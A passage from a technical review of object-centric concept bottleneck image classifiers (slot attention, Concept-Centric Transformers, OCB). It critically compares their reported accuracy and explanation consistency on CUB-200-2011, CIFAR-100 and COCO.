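Random starting values cause a separate problem for anyone who wants a slot to stand for a particular concept, since a slot that takes the bird in one photograph may take the water in the next. Jia, Liu and Huang (2022), in *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization*, gave each slot its own learned starting vector. Their version, BO-QSA, also traces the error through only one final round, but that alone would never adjust the starting vectors. Before the final round, it therefore computes

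slot = fixed(slot) + start − fixed(start)

where "fixed" means that training treats the value as a constant. The two starting terms cancel, so the slot keeps its value, but the error can now reach the starting vector and adjust it.

Jia and colleagues tested how well the versions separate an animal from its background. The table shows the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as a share of their combined area.

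| Version | Starting values | Overlap, birds | Overlap, dogs, same encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 35.6% | 71.0% |
| Implicit | Random | 63.7% | 80.8% |
| BO-QSA | Learned for each slot | 71.0% | 82.5% |

The differences in the bird column come partly from the decoders the models use to rebuild the image, as well as from the starting vectors. With a simpler decoder, BO-QSA reached 25.1% on birds, below the original. The dog column is a fairer comparison, and BO-QSA leads the implicit version there by less than two points. Learned starting vectors without the correction above scored 59.3% on dogs, worse than random ones.

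These tests measure whether a slot can find the whole animal. Most concepts in CUB-200-2011, however, describe parts, such as a wing or a forehead, and a slot that covers the entire bird doesn't separate its red wing from its black belly. Jia and colleagues found that BO-QSA's slots tended to represent the same kind of thing across images, such as a colour or a position, but they could not control which kind.

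### How Concept-Centric Transformers use the slots

Hong and colleagues control what each slot stands for by training with concept labels. They keep most of the Concept Transformer and replace its fixed concept vectors with slots, one per concept:

1. Slot attention fills the slots **s**_c from the photograph's patch vectors.
2. The model adds a position vector to each slot, **ŝ**_c = **s**_c + **p**_c, to mark which concept the slot belongs to.
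3. A second attention layer compares every patch with every slot. The average attention to a slot over all patches is the concept's relevance, *γ*_c.
4. Linear maps turn each slot into one weight *β* per class.

Each class's total is still the sum of relevances times weights, as in the Concept Transformer, but the weights *β* now come from the slots, so they change with the photograph. In the earlier blackbird example, the relevances of "red wing", "black underparts" and "yellow eye" were 0.300, 0.475 and 0.225, and the totals were 1.925 for the red-winged blackbird and 0.725 for Brewer's blackbird. Suppose another photograph has the same relevances, but its slots change the weight of "red wing" from 4 to 1 for the red-winged blackbird and from −3 to 1 for Brewer's blackbird. The totals become 1.025 and 1.925, so the model predicts Brewer's blackbird. A user who sees only the relevances would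 get the same explanation for two different labels.

The proof of the Concept Transformer's Proposition 1 still holds for a single photograph. But a concept's preferred class, the one for which it has its highest weight, can now differ between photographs, so the proposition no longer connects "red wing" with one species across the whole dataset.

In the original and implicit versions, all slots start from the same distribution and go through the same calculations, so on average the slot for "red wing" contains the same information as the slot for "yellow eye". Only the position vector **p**_c distinguishes the two concepts, and it is the same for every photograph, much like the fixed vectors that the slots were meant to replace. The slots still add information about the photograph, but that information isn't tied to a particular concept. BO-QSA doesn't have this limitation, because each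 of its slots has its own starting vector.

Three penalties guide the training:

total loss = label loss + *λ*₁ × explanation loss + *λ*₂ × sparsity loss

The explanation loss is the same as in the Concept Transformer. The sparsity loss needs no annotations and averages −*a* log *a* over all attention values *a*, which favours attention to few concepts. If a patch divides its attention equally among three concepts, the average is 0.37. If the split is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.21, and if one concept gets all the attention, it is zero. This loss rewards concentrated attention whether or not the concept is right, so a sparse explanation isn't evidence of a correct one. Hong and colleagues set *λ*₁ to 1 and *λ*₂ to 0.5 on both CUB and CIFAR-100.

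The explanation loss applies only to the second attention layer, whose values users see. No penalty requires slot attention to fill the "red wing" slot from the patches that this layer highlights. The slot could gather its content from the water while the displayed attention falls on the wing, and the weights *β* would then depend on the water.

As in the Concept Transformer, separate modules handle the part and global concepts of birds, and the model averages their totals. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the two kinds of concept as independent and that adding up contributions ignores relations between concepts.

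### Why the slots cannot separate objects on CIFAR-100

The module for global concepts receives only one input, a vector that summarises the whole image. This also applies to CIFAR-100, where all 100 concepts are class names. With a single input, step 4 of slot attention divides each slot's share by itself, which always gives 1. Every slot then receives the same information, however the shares were divided, so competition has no effect. The slots can differ only through their starting values and position vectors.

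Any advantage over the Concept Transformer on CIFAR-100 must therefore come from something other than separating objects, such as the extra layers or the recurrent update. (Hong and colleagues' formula for the second attention layer seems to apply the softmax across inputs. With one input, that would give every concept an attention of 1, so their program presumably applies it across concepts.)

Concept accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.3% with original slot attention and 83.3–83.4% with the other two versions. However, Hong and colleagues ran the original for one round and the others for three, so the gap may partly reflect the number of rounds. They say one round worked better for the original in their model, whereas Locatello and colleagues had found a clear benefit from training with more than one.

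### Cutting out the objects first

Slots have to learn what counts as an object. The model in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, called OCB, leaves this to a detector that other researchers have already trained:

1. The detector proposes boxes that may contain an object, each with a certainty score.
2. A filter removes boxes that are very small, nearly as large as the image, or too uncertain. If two boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the more certain one. At most *k* boxes remain.
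3. The program cuts out each box, enlarges or shrinks it to a standard size, and scores the concepts on it. It also scores them on the whole image.
4. It combines all the scores into one list.
5. A linear label head predicts the label from that list.

Only the label head needs training. SpLiCE produces the concept scores by describing CLIP's vector for an image with a few words from a large vocabulary. The detector is either Mask R-CNN, trained on the objects in the photo collection COCO, or Segment Anything (SAM), which can outline objects of any kind.

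Step 4 can work in several ways. Suppose "pelican" scores 0.3 on the whole image, 0.5 on the first box and 0.4 on the second, and the detector didn't fill the third box.

| Method | What the label head receives for "pelican" | Length of the list for *C* concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | (*k* + 1) × *C* |
| Sum | 1.2 | *C* |
| Maximum | 0.5 | *C* |
| Count of nonzero scores | 3 | *C* |
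| Sum and count | 1.2 and 3 | 2 × *C* |

There are two pelicans, but the count is 3 because it includes the whole image. Concatenation keeps every score separate, but the list grows with the number of boxes. The boxes are also ordered by certainty, so the head has to learn what "pelican" means separately for each position in that order.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* warns that every method except concatenation may hide which object a concept came from. That original problem would return in full only if the program discarded the separate scores. With the sum, for instance, a linear head with a weight of 2 for "pelican" adds 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the total, so each box's contribution is known exactly. With the maximum, the program can look up which box had the highest score. The count makes it harder to attribute a label to a clearly visible object, because a faint match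 counts as much as a strong one.

### What OCB gained from the objects

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* reports results on four photo collections. In PASCAL VOC and COCO, a photograph can have several labels. For each label, the model has to rank the photographs that have it above those that don't, and the ranking is scored by mean average precision, which is 100% if the ranking is perfect. In SUN397, the model has to identify the type of scene, such as "desert sand". In COCOLogic, which the paper introduces, it has to identify which of ten logical rules a photograph satisfies. Results on these last two collections are given as label accuracy.

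The comparison models apply SpLiCE only to the whole image. Because OCB's boxes add concepts, one comparison model uses a weaker sparsity setting, which gives it about as many nonzero concepts as OCB. The last column shows results for OCB with the same settings on every dataset.

| Dataset | Whole image | Whole image, more concepts | OCB, Mask R-CNN | OCB, SAM | OCB, Mask R-CNN, maximum, up to 7 boxes |
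|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 82.4% | 82.9% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| COCO, broad categories | 84.7% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| COCO, narrow categories | 59.2% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| SUN397 | 74.8% | 74.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 74.0% |
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% |

With Mask R-CNN, OCB beat the stronger comparison model by 0.4 to 2.9 points in the first four rows and by 8.8 points on COCOLogic. On the two COCO tasks, using more concepts from the whole image was enough to produce about half the gain or more.

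The OCB results also benefit from settings that vary by dataset. The PASCAL VOC figure matches the sum and count of up to three boxes, and the COCO figures match the maximum of up to ten. With the same settings on every dataset, as in the last column, the lead over the stronger comparison model shrinks to 0.4 points on PASCAL VOC and becomes a deficit of 0.8 points on SUN397. With up to seven boxes, all five ways of combining the scores did worse on SUN397 than the whole-image model. Extra boxes probably add noise when the label describes the scene rather than an object in it.

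More boxes helped steadily on COCO's narrow categories, where the maximum rose from 60.9% with one box to 64.1% with ten. On PASCAL VOC, they helped only the counting methods. On COCOLogic, the sum peaked at 68.8% with three boxes and fell to 65.4% with ten, as poorer detections started to trigger the wrong rules.

The strongest evidence for forming concepts from separate objects comes from COCOLogic, where each class is defined by a rule about the objects in an image. An image belongs to "Empty Seat", for example, if it contains a couch or chair and no person. The rules use the same COCO object categories that Mask R-CNN learned to detect. When the general-purpose SAM replaces Mask R-CNN, the lead over the stronger comparison model falls from 8.8 points to 2.4, so much of the gain depends on a detector suited to the task.

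The five largest of the ten classes contain 98% of the roughly 24,500 images, while "Animal Meets Traffic" has only 24, so overall accuracy hardly reflects the rarer rules. None of the rules depends on how many objects of one category are present. "Pair of Pets" requires two of the categories cat, dog and bird, so two dogs don't satisfy it. This may explain why adding the count to the sum didn't help. With three boxes, sum and count together reached 61.8%, and the sum alone reached 68.8%.

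It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding objects and how much from enlarging the cutouts, which gives CLIP more detail than it gets from the whole image. The stronger comparison model has as many concepts as OCB but lacks this extra detail. A test with randomly placed boxes could separate the two effects, but the published ablations vary only the detector, the way of combining scores and the number of boxes.

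The paper checks the concepts themselves only through examples. In one, the boxes add "fork" and "wine glass" to the description of a table, and in another they reveal a second pelican. Small cutouts sometimes produce wrong concepts, and OCB inherits any mistakes CLIP makes.

The OCB paper reports no results on CUB-200-2011 or CIFAR-100, and its design is less useful for these datasets because most of their images show a single object. In a bird photograph, a detector would usually return one box around the whole bird. That could remove some background, but it would not show whether the "red wing" score came from the wing.

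## How large are the accuracy gaps, and what else differs between the models?

The OCB paper has no results on CUB-200-2011 or CIFAR-100, so the claim that object-centric designs are more accurate on these datasets rests mainly on the Concept-Centric Transformer. Hong and colleagues state in the published paper that it classifies better than all baselines on every problem they tried. Its lead ranges from 0.9 to about 14 percentage points. The largest leads are over models with a different backbone, different training labels, or both.

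### CIFAR-100 superclasses

In this task, a model's accuracy on the 100 classes is its concept accuracy.

| Model | Backbone | Trained on the 100 classes | Superclass accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Centric Transformer, best version | ViT-Tiny | Yes | 93.0% | 83.4% |
| Concept Transformer | ViT-Tiny | Yes | 92.1% | 73.3% |
| Plain network | ViT-Tiny | No | 86.2% | – |
| MultiplexNet | Wide ResNet | Yes | 85.4% | 74.4% |
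| Hierarchical model | Wide ResNet | Yes | 84.7% | 71.2% |
| DL2 | Wide ResNet | Yes | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Plain network | Wide ResNet | No | 83.2% | – |

Most of the prototype models reached 82% to 84% accuracy on the superclasses. MultiplexNet and DL2 add logical rules to training, for example that a picture classified as a baby must also be classified as people. Hong and colleagues copied the four Wide ResNet results from the MultiplexNet paper.

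The new model is 6.8 percentage points more accurate than the plain ViT-Tiny. The Concept Transformer, which has no slots, is 5.9 points more accurate than ViT-Tiny. Replacing its fixed concept vectors with slots adds the other 0.9 points, equivalent to classifying 90 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. This gain can't come from separating objects, because the slots receive only one vector per image in this task.

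The 5.9-point difference may come partly from the labels. The plain network learns only that babies and men both belong to "people", while the two transformers also learn to tell them apart. Testing this would need a plain ViT-Tiny trained on the 100 classes, with each predicted class converted to its superclass before scoring, so that mistaking a boy for a baby would not count as an error. The Wide ResNet gained only 1.1 to 2.2 points from methods that use the class labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. But those methods use the labels differently from the two transformers, and a ViT-Tiny might gain more or less than the Wide ResNet did.

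The plain ViT-Tiny might also have been more accurate with other training settings. Hong and colleagues looked for settings that made it perform about as well as the Wide ResNet, then used them for both transformers. Using the same settings for both is fair, but matching an older network doesn't show how accurate the ViT-Tiny can be.

The prototype models learned from the 20 superclasses alone. ProtoPNet had 1,000 prototypes, or 50 per superclass, and its deformable version had 100. BotCL had only 10 concepts, although its developers had used 50 for the birds. The two transformers had 100 named concepts. Because the models differed in training and size, these results can't show whether slots are better than prototypes.

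The comparison of class accuracy is better controlled. The two transformers share a backbone, labels and training settings, and are almost the same size (6.0 million and 5.7 million parameters). The new model gives the most attention to the right class for 83.4% of the images, 10.1 points more than the Concept Transformer's 73.3%. The Concept Transformer's 95% interval over three training runs is 2.9 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. So the new model's clearest gain on CIFAR-100 is in identifying the concept rather than predicting the label. A ViT-Tiny trained as an ordinary classifier on the 100 classes would show whether 83.4% is high for this backbone or 73.3% is low.

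### Birds

The next table combines the main results from the published paper with some from its first version.

| Model | Backbone | Origin of the figure | Label accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-Centric Transformer, published version | Best of several large networks | New experiment | 91.2% |
| Concept-Centric Transformer, first version | ViT-Large | New experiment | 90.0% |
| Best prototype model | As in its own paper | Copied | 86.5% |
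| Concept Transformer | Apparently ViT-Large | Rerun | 86.4% |
| ProtoPFormer | As in its own paper | Copied | 84.9% |
| ProtoPNet | Three networks combined | Copied | 84.8% |
| Concept embeddings | ResNet-34 | Copied | 77.1% |

The new model's 14.1-point lead over concept embeddings was measured with very different backbones. Concept embeddings used a ResNet-34, which has about 21 million parameters, while the new model used three large networks with roughly 200 to 300 million each. (The paper's appendix lists one of them, ConvNeXt-Large, at 50 million, but the standard version has almost 200 million.) The three large networks were also trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many images as the commonly used subset and many more categories.

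Hong and colleagues copied several of the older figures in their table from Rigotti and colleagues, who had taken them from the ProtoPNet paper. Rigotti and colleagues kept each model's best result, whether it came from full photographs or from photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet's 84.8%, for instance, comes from cropped photographs.

The Concept Transformer is the only fair comparison in the table, because it was rerun, apparently with the same ViT-Large backbone. With that backbone, the new model led it by 3.6 points in the first version of the paper, and would lead by 2.0 points against the 88.0% that Rigotti and colleagues originally reported for it. The published lead is larger, at 4.8 points, partly because Hong and colleagues tried their own model with three backbones and three kinds of slot attention and reported the best result, but list only one set-up for the Concept Transformer.

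The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, also differed, at 0.00005 for the Concept Transformer and 0.00001 for the new model with ViT-Large. Large pretrained networks can be sensitive to this setting. Running the Concept Transformer at the lower rate would show how much of the 3.6-point gap comes from the design.

In the first version, Hong and colleagues used slots only for the global concepts and kept fixed vectors for the concepts that describe parts, as in the Concept Transformer. The 3.6-point lead therefore can't come from separating a bird's parts. It may come from the extra layers or the learning rate.

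Two important baselines are missing. One is the original concept bottleneck model, which appears in neither the CIFAR-100 table nor the CUB table, although Koh and colleagues had reported 80.1% on CUB with an Inception-v3 backbone. The other is a plain ViT-Large trained only to name the species. The first version instead uses B-CNN, a 2015 convolutional network with 85.1% accuracy, as its baseline without explanations. Beating B-CNN doesn't show how the concept layer affects the accuracy of a much newer backbone.

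### Accuracy without concept labels

Hong and colleagues also trained both transformers on CUB without the concept annotations, which tie concepts to features such as "red wing". The Concept Transformer's accuracy fell by 11.0 points and the new model's by only 0.3. The new model's high accuracy therefore hardly depends on the annotations, and they account for almost none of its lead over other models, though they may still make its explanations more meaningful.

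The two designs probably behave differently because the new model's weights depend on the photograph, which gives it another way to use the image when its concepts have no names.

Annotations raise the Concept Transformer's accuracy by 11 points, but the new model reaches about 90% without them, using a large backbone. The annotations therefore don't seem to supply information the backbone lacks. They may instead make the Concept Transformer easier to train.

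Changing the strength of the concept supervision gave a similar result. In the published appendix, the new model was most accurate on CUB when the weight on the explanation loss was somewhere between 0 and 10, and its accuracy fell steadily at higher weights. Training the model too strongly to match the annotations can therefore reduce label accuracy.

An experiment on ImageNet compares the new model with a plain network, both trained with only class labels. They had the same learning rate and a ViT-Small backbone, and the new model learned 50 unnamed concepts. It was more accurate in most tests, but no better or slightly worse with 800 or more classes. With 150 concepts, it was more accurate than the plain network when the test included all 1,000 classes. So the design can improve accuracy without concept labels, depending on the number of concepts.

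### Data splits and the two versions of the paper

The smaller bird test set, with 4,794 images instead of 5,794, probably has little effect. Accuracy on the 1,000 omitted images would have to differ by almost six points from accuracy on the rest to change the overall accuracy by one point. But taking the validation images from the test set leaves all 5,994 official training images for training. Some groups use 10% of those for validation, which leaves them about 600 fewer to train on.

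The CIFAR-100 image counts, which exceed the size of the dataset, look like a copying error. The first version gives the same counts (55,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images) for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that contains 70,000 images. The published version also gives the CIFAR-100 image size as 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit. The real split is therefore unknown, but the counts aren't evidence that test images were used in training.

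The published version reports higher accuracy for the new model, while the Concept Transformer's figures stay the same.

| Result for the new model | First version | Published version, best |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classes | 80.3% | 83.4% |
| CUB species | 90.0% | 91.2% |

The first version used only the original slot attention. The published paper added implicit slot attention and BO-QSA, two backbones for the birds and a larger set of prototype models. It also replaced the digit experiment with ImageNet. On the digits, the Concept Transformer had reached 97.9% and the new model 98.9% after ten passes through the training data. The new model's lead over the Concept Transformer on the CIFAR-100 superclasses was only 0.5 points in the first version. The later improvements in slot attention nearly doubled it, to just under a point.

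### What a controlled comparison needs

To measure the effect of a concept layer, researchers need a plain model with the same backbone, pretraining and image size. If the concept model learns from extra labels, the plain model should too. Koh and colleagues included such a control, the network that predicted concepts alongside the species without a bottleneck, and the extra labels raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

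The kind of concept label also matters. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck model and a concept embedding model on CUB with the same ResNet-18, once with class-level labels and once with image-level labels.

| Model | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings | 76.9% | 67.5% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 72.6% | 58.2% |

The embedding model's accuracy was 4.3 points higher than the other model's with class-level labels and 9.3 points higher with image-level labels. Changing the labels affected each model's accuracy more than changing the design did.

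Details of the architecture can also matter more than the named design. In a separate experiment with a ResNet-50, Saralajew and colleagues compared using one shared layer to score all the concepts with using a separate layer for each concept. A linear classifier on the finished concept scores reached 64.7% with the shared layer and 72.1% with separate ones. They changed such choices within a single model template, which makes the cause of a difference easier to find. But they caution that they did not test every combination, and that replacing a backbone may change more than the property being studied.

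The training scheme and the concept list can have even larger effects. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) used the same frozen backbone throughout, a ViT-B from DINOv3, a family of image models trained without labels. The new bottleneck assigns most concepts to specific body parts. Ramachandram trained it on CUB both jointly, which let the species labels influence the concept scores, and sequentially, which prevented this.

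| Concepts | Joint training | Sequential training |
|---|---|---|
| All 312 attributes | 89.0% | 77.1% |
| The 112 attributes chosen by Koh and colleagues | 82.8% | 69.7% |

The highest and lowest accuracies are 19.3 points apart, a wider gap than the one between Concept-Centric Transformers and concept embeddings. Joint training added 11.9 points with the full list of 312 attributes and 13.1 with the shorter list. Ramachandram attributes this gain to extra information about the species contained in the exact values of the concept scores. Using the full list added 6 to 7 points, probably because the shorter one omits many rare attributes that help distinguish species. A comparison that uses the same backbone but different training methods or attribute lists could easily favour the wrong design.

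The number of concepts affects accuracy even when a program generates them. *Concepts from Representations* reports that average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB rose with the number of concepts and almost levelled off at 300, and that accuracy was reasonable with only 50.

Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the design, backbone and concept list are the same. With a ResNet-18 and 112 class-level concepts, Park measured 69.6% accuracy for concept embeddings, while Saralajew and colleagues measured 76.9%. The 7.3-point difference must come from other parts of the set-up, such as the training schedule or the image preparation. It is larger than the Concept-Centric Transformer's lead over the Concept Transformer in label accuracy on either dataset. A lead of a few points doesn't mean much unless one group trains all the models with similar care and repeats each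 run several times.

### Recent comparisons with plain models

*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares eight concept models, both earlier and new, with a plain classifier on the same backbone, CLIP ViT-L/14. The plain classifier is a *linear probe*, a single linear layer trained on the frozen image encoder's features. CIFAR-100 accuracy is measured on the 100 classes, not the 20 superclasses.

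| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| CoAt-CBM, the new model | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Linear probe, no concepts | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| HybridCBM | 86.2% | 84.3% |
| LaBo | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| ResCBM | 85.2% | 82.1% |
| DOT-CBM | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc with residual path | 83.6% | 57.7% |
| Label-free | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Post-hoc | 80.2% | 56.2% |

All seven earlier models were less accurate than the linear probe on both datasets. The best of them, HybridCBM, trailed it by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points on CUB. Differences this small may not be reliable, because another table in the same paper lists HybridCBM at 85.3% on CIFAR-100 instead of 86.2%.

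CoAt-CBM beat the linear probe by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.7 on CUB. Its attention layer has one learned query for each concept, which gathers information from the vectors for all the image patches and the whole image. The model compares the result with CLIP's text vector for the concept to get a score, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores. The linear probe has no comparable attention layer, so the two models share a backbone but differ in what they can learn from its features.

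In an ablation, LoRA, a method that adds small trainable parts to the encoder, replaced the attention layer. The bottleneck then reached 87.8% on CIFAR-100 and 85.8% on CUB, and its lead over the linear probe fell to 0.6 and 0.3 points, respectively. The attention layer therefore seems to produce most of the gain. Comparing the model with a plain classifier that has the same attention layer but no concepts would show whether the bottleneck itself still lowers accuracy.

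The number of queries affected accuracy much more on CUB than on CIFAR-100. With 1% of the usual number, CoAt-CBM reached 73.5% on CUB and 85.3% on CIFAR-100. With 10%, it reached 86.3% and 87.1%, above the linear probe on CUB but just below it on CIFAR-100. Whether this bottleneck appears to reduce accuracy therefore depends partly on the number of queries.

The other recent comparisons on CUB show differences between concept models, but not how much accuracy is lost by using concepts, because neither Saralajew and colleagues nor Ramachandram reports results for a plain network trained on the same features. Ramachandram also compares the new model's 88.9% with DOT-CBM's 85.4% and points out that the new model has the smaller backbone. But DOT-CBM used DINOv2, which is from the previous generation, so the new model's backbone isn't necessarily weaker. DOT-CBM's accuracy also varies with the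 backbone, from 83.8% with CLIP to 85.4% with DINOv2.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model's concepts fit the images, even when the compared models share a backbone. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* tested CoAt-CBM with and without a loss that raises the scores of concepts listed for the image's class, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the highest-scoring concepts were relevant to each image.

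| CoAt-CBM | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Relevant concepts | CUB accuracy | Relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the concept loss | 89.2% | 68.6% | 89.1% | 72.5% |
| Without it | 89.1% | 15.0% | 88.5% | 37.6% |

Removing the loss lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on CUB, but it lowered the share of relevant concepts by more than 50 points on CIFAR-100 and almost 35 points on CUB. Like the Concept-Centric Transformer on birds, the model could predict the label almost as well without training that ties its concepts to their names.

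## Are object-centric explanations more consistent?

Hong and colleagues claim a second advantage for Concept-Centric Transformers besides accuracy. They say the model gives "more consistent" explanations than the baselines, but they publish no consistency score. The word can mean at least three things:

- *Class agreement*: photographs of the same class get the same leading concepts.
- *Part consistency*: a concept or prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs.
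- *Stability*: an explanation stays the same after a small change to the photograph, such as added noise.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A prototype that always lands on the water behind a bird may be very stable, but it never marks a body part. (Some papers use the word for other measures, such as the "semantic" and "object" consistency of a bottleneck called OA-CBM.)

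### The examples from Concept-Centric Transformers

Hong and colleagues compare the models on two CIFAR-100 photographs, one of a boy and one of a shark. The Concept Transformer gave the most attention to "baby" for the boy and "ray" for the shark, while the new model gave the most attention to the right class in both. These examples show that the Concept Transformer can pick the wrong concept, but not that it is inconsistent. Showing inconsistency would take at least two photographs of boys in which it gave the most attention to different concepts.

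The bird examples do compare several photographs of one species:

| True species | Concept Transformer's labels | What Hong and colleagues point out |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's cormorant | Pelagic cormorant every time | The explanations include attributes typical of the pelagic cormorant |
| Olive-sided flycatcher | Western wood pewee every time | The explanations include black eyes and black legs, which are important for the pewee |
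| A warbler | Prothonotary, pine and magnolia warbler | The first two explanations differ only in whether they include a black under-tail |

The new model labelled all these birds correctly. Among them, the Concept Transformer was inconsistent only on the warblers. It mislabelled the cormorants and the flycatchers, but it used the same wrong label each time within each group.

The selection of examples also favours the new model. Hong and colleagues show birds that only the new model labels correctly, and birds that both models misclassify, which they blame on part concepts that several species share. They show no bird that only the Concept Transformer gets right, though there are probably some. The new model's published accuracy is 91.2% and the Concept Transformer's is 86.4%, so there must be at least 230 photographs, out of 4,794 in the test set, that only the new model labels correctly.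 A few such photographs can show that a kind of mistake occurs, but not how often.

Hong and colleagues also argue that the new model's attention is sparser, which they take as a sign of more confident and robust decisions. But sparse attention isn't necessarily consistent, because a model could put all its attention on "boy" in one photograph and on "baby" in the next. They again give only examples as evidence, with no average over the test images.

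Hong and colleagues also trained smaller versions without concept annotations and looked at where each learned concept appeared, which is closer to measuring part consistency. In a version with 20 concepts for 50 bird species, one concept highlights birds' feet and another the heads of red parrots. A third covers the beak, eyes and tail together, and a fourth outlines seagulls by highlighting the background. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that extra training losses might make individual concepts more consistent and more distinct from each other.

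### Why concept accuracy doesn't measure class agreement

The paper's closest measure of consistency is concept accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is 83.4% for the new model and 73.3% for the Concept Transformer. Hong and colleagues check each image separately, so this score doesn't compare explanations across images. For example, a model that gave the most attention to "baby" in every photograph of a boy would have perfect class agreement for boys but a concept accuracy of zero.

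Concept accuracy sets a minimum for class agreement. If the right concept leads in a share *p* of a class's images, it leads in both of two random images from that class with a probability of about *p*². Averaged over all classes, this is at least the square of the overall accuracy, or about 70% for the new model and 54% for the Concept Transformer. Agreement could be as high as 100% for either model, because a model can make the same mistake on every image of a class. The new model is probably more consistent, but these figures don't prove it. Counting the pairs of same-class images that share a leading concept would settle the question, using only the attention values that both models already produce.

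Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) measured class agreement in *Beyond Patches*, but for a different model, PCMNet. It divides an image into parts that compete for each position, an approach partly inspired by slot attention, and then scores learned concepts on those parts. They calculated the cosine similarity between the lists of scores for different photographs, where 100% means that two lists are proportional.

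| Model | Similarity, same species | Similarity, different species | Label accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMNet | 58.6% | 1.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 without concepts | 57.4% | 25.5% | 81.2% |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 54.8% | 7.8% | 85.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.5% | 10.2% | 81.5% |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 42.3% | 15.6% | 82.0% |

Within a species, PCMNet's lists were only 1.2 points more similar than the unnamed features of a plain ResNet-50, which scored higher than all three prototype models. On a dataset of car models, the plain network scored 83.5% and PCMNet 55.3%. Features that are active in almost every image automatically make the lists similar. For example, the lists (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have a similarity of 82%.

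Alehdaghi and colleagues therefore also want different species to have dissimilar lists, and PCMNet does best on this by a wide margin. This is probably partly because PCMNet forms its concepts by clustering the parts of each species separately, so birds of different species tend to activate different concepts.

### How to score part consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) introduced scores for part consistency and stability in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They use the positions of the 15 body parts in CUB-200-2011:

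1. Enlarge a prototype's similarity map to the size of the photograph and find its highest point.
2. Draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around that point and list the body parts inside it.
3. Repeat this for every test photograph of the prototype's species.
4. Call the prototype consistent if any one part is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs.

The *consistency score* is the share of prototypes that pass. For the *stability score*, Huang and colleagues add random noise to each photograph and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. They average the results over all photographs and prototypes.

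Suppose a model has two prototypes for a species with five test photographs. The table lists the parts in each box.

| Photograph | Prototype A | A with noise | Prototype B | B with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, crown | Beak, crown | Wing | Wing |
| 2 | Beak | Beak | Belly | Belly |
| 3 | Beak, crown | Beak | Wing | Wing |
| 4 | Beak | Beak | Tail | None |
| 5 | Wing | Wing | Wing | Wing |

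Prototype A's box contains the beak in four of five photographs (80%), so it just passes. Prototype B's box contains the wing most often, but in only 60% of photographs, so it fails. The model's consistency score is therefore 50%. Noise changes the list once for each prototype, in photograph 3 for A and photograph 4 for B, so the stability score is 80%. Prototype B is as stable as A even though its box moves around the bird from one photograph to the next.

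The stability formula counts a prototype as stable even if its box contains no body parts before or after the noise, because the two empty lists match. A prototype that always lands on the background could therefore have a stability of 100% and still fail the consistency test.

The consistency score can also be too strict. CUB labels the left and right wings separately, so unless researchers merge the two labels, a prototype that always matches a wing can be scored as inconsistent because the birds face different ways.

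### Scores beside accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested five existing prototype networks and one of their own, which later papers call EvalProtoPNet. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer backbones in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. Their own model clusters each species' patch features and uses the average of each cluster as a prototype. The DINOv2 columns show results with five prototypes per species. TesNet, one of the older models, trains each species' prototypes to point in different directions.

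| Model | ResNet-34: consistency | Stability | Accuracy | DINOv2 ViT-B: consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% | 1.3% | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% | 57.5% | 89.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% | 2.8% | 80.4% | 88.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 90.4% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 67.8% | 74.4% | 90.1% |
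| Zhu and colleagues' model | – | – | – | 66.4% | 83.0% | 90.8% |

With ResNet-34, the more accurate models were generally also more consistent. Huang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and consistency go together, since a model that compares one bird's head with another's belly should make more mistakes. But some of their results don't fit this pattern. Five combined ProtoTree networks, which arrange their prototypes in a decision tree and had backbones pretrained on nature photographs, reached 87.2% accuracy but only 16.8% consistency.

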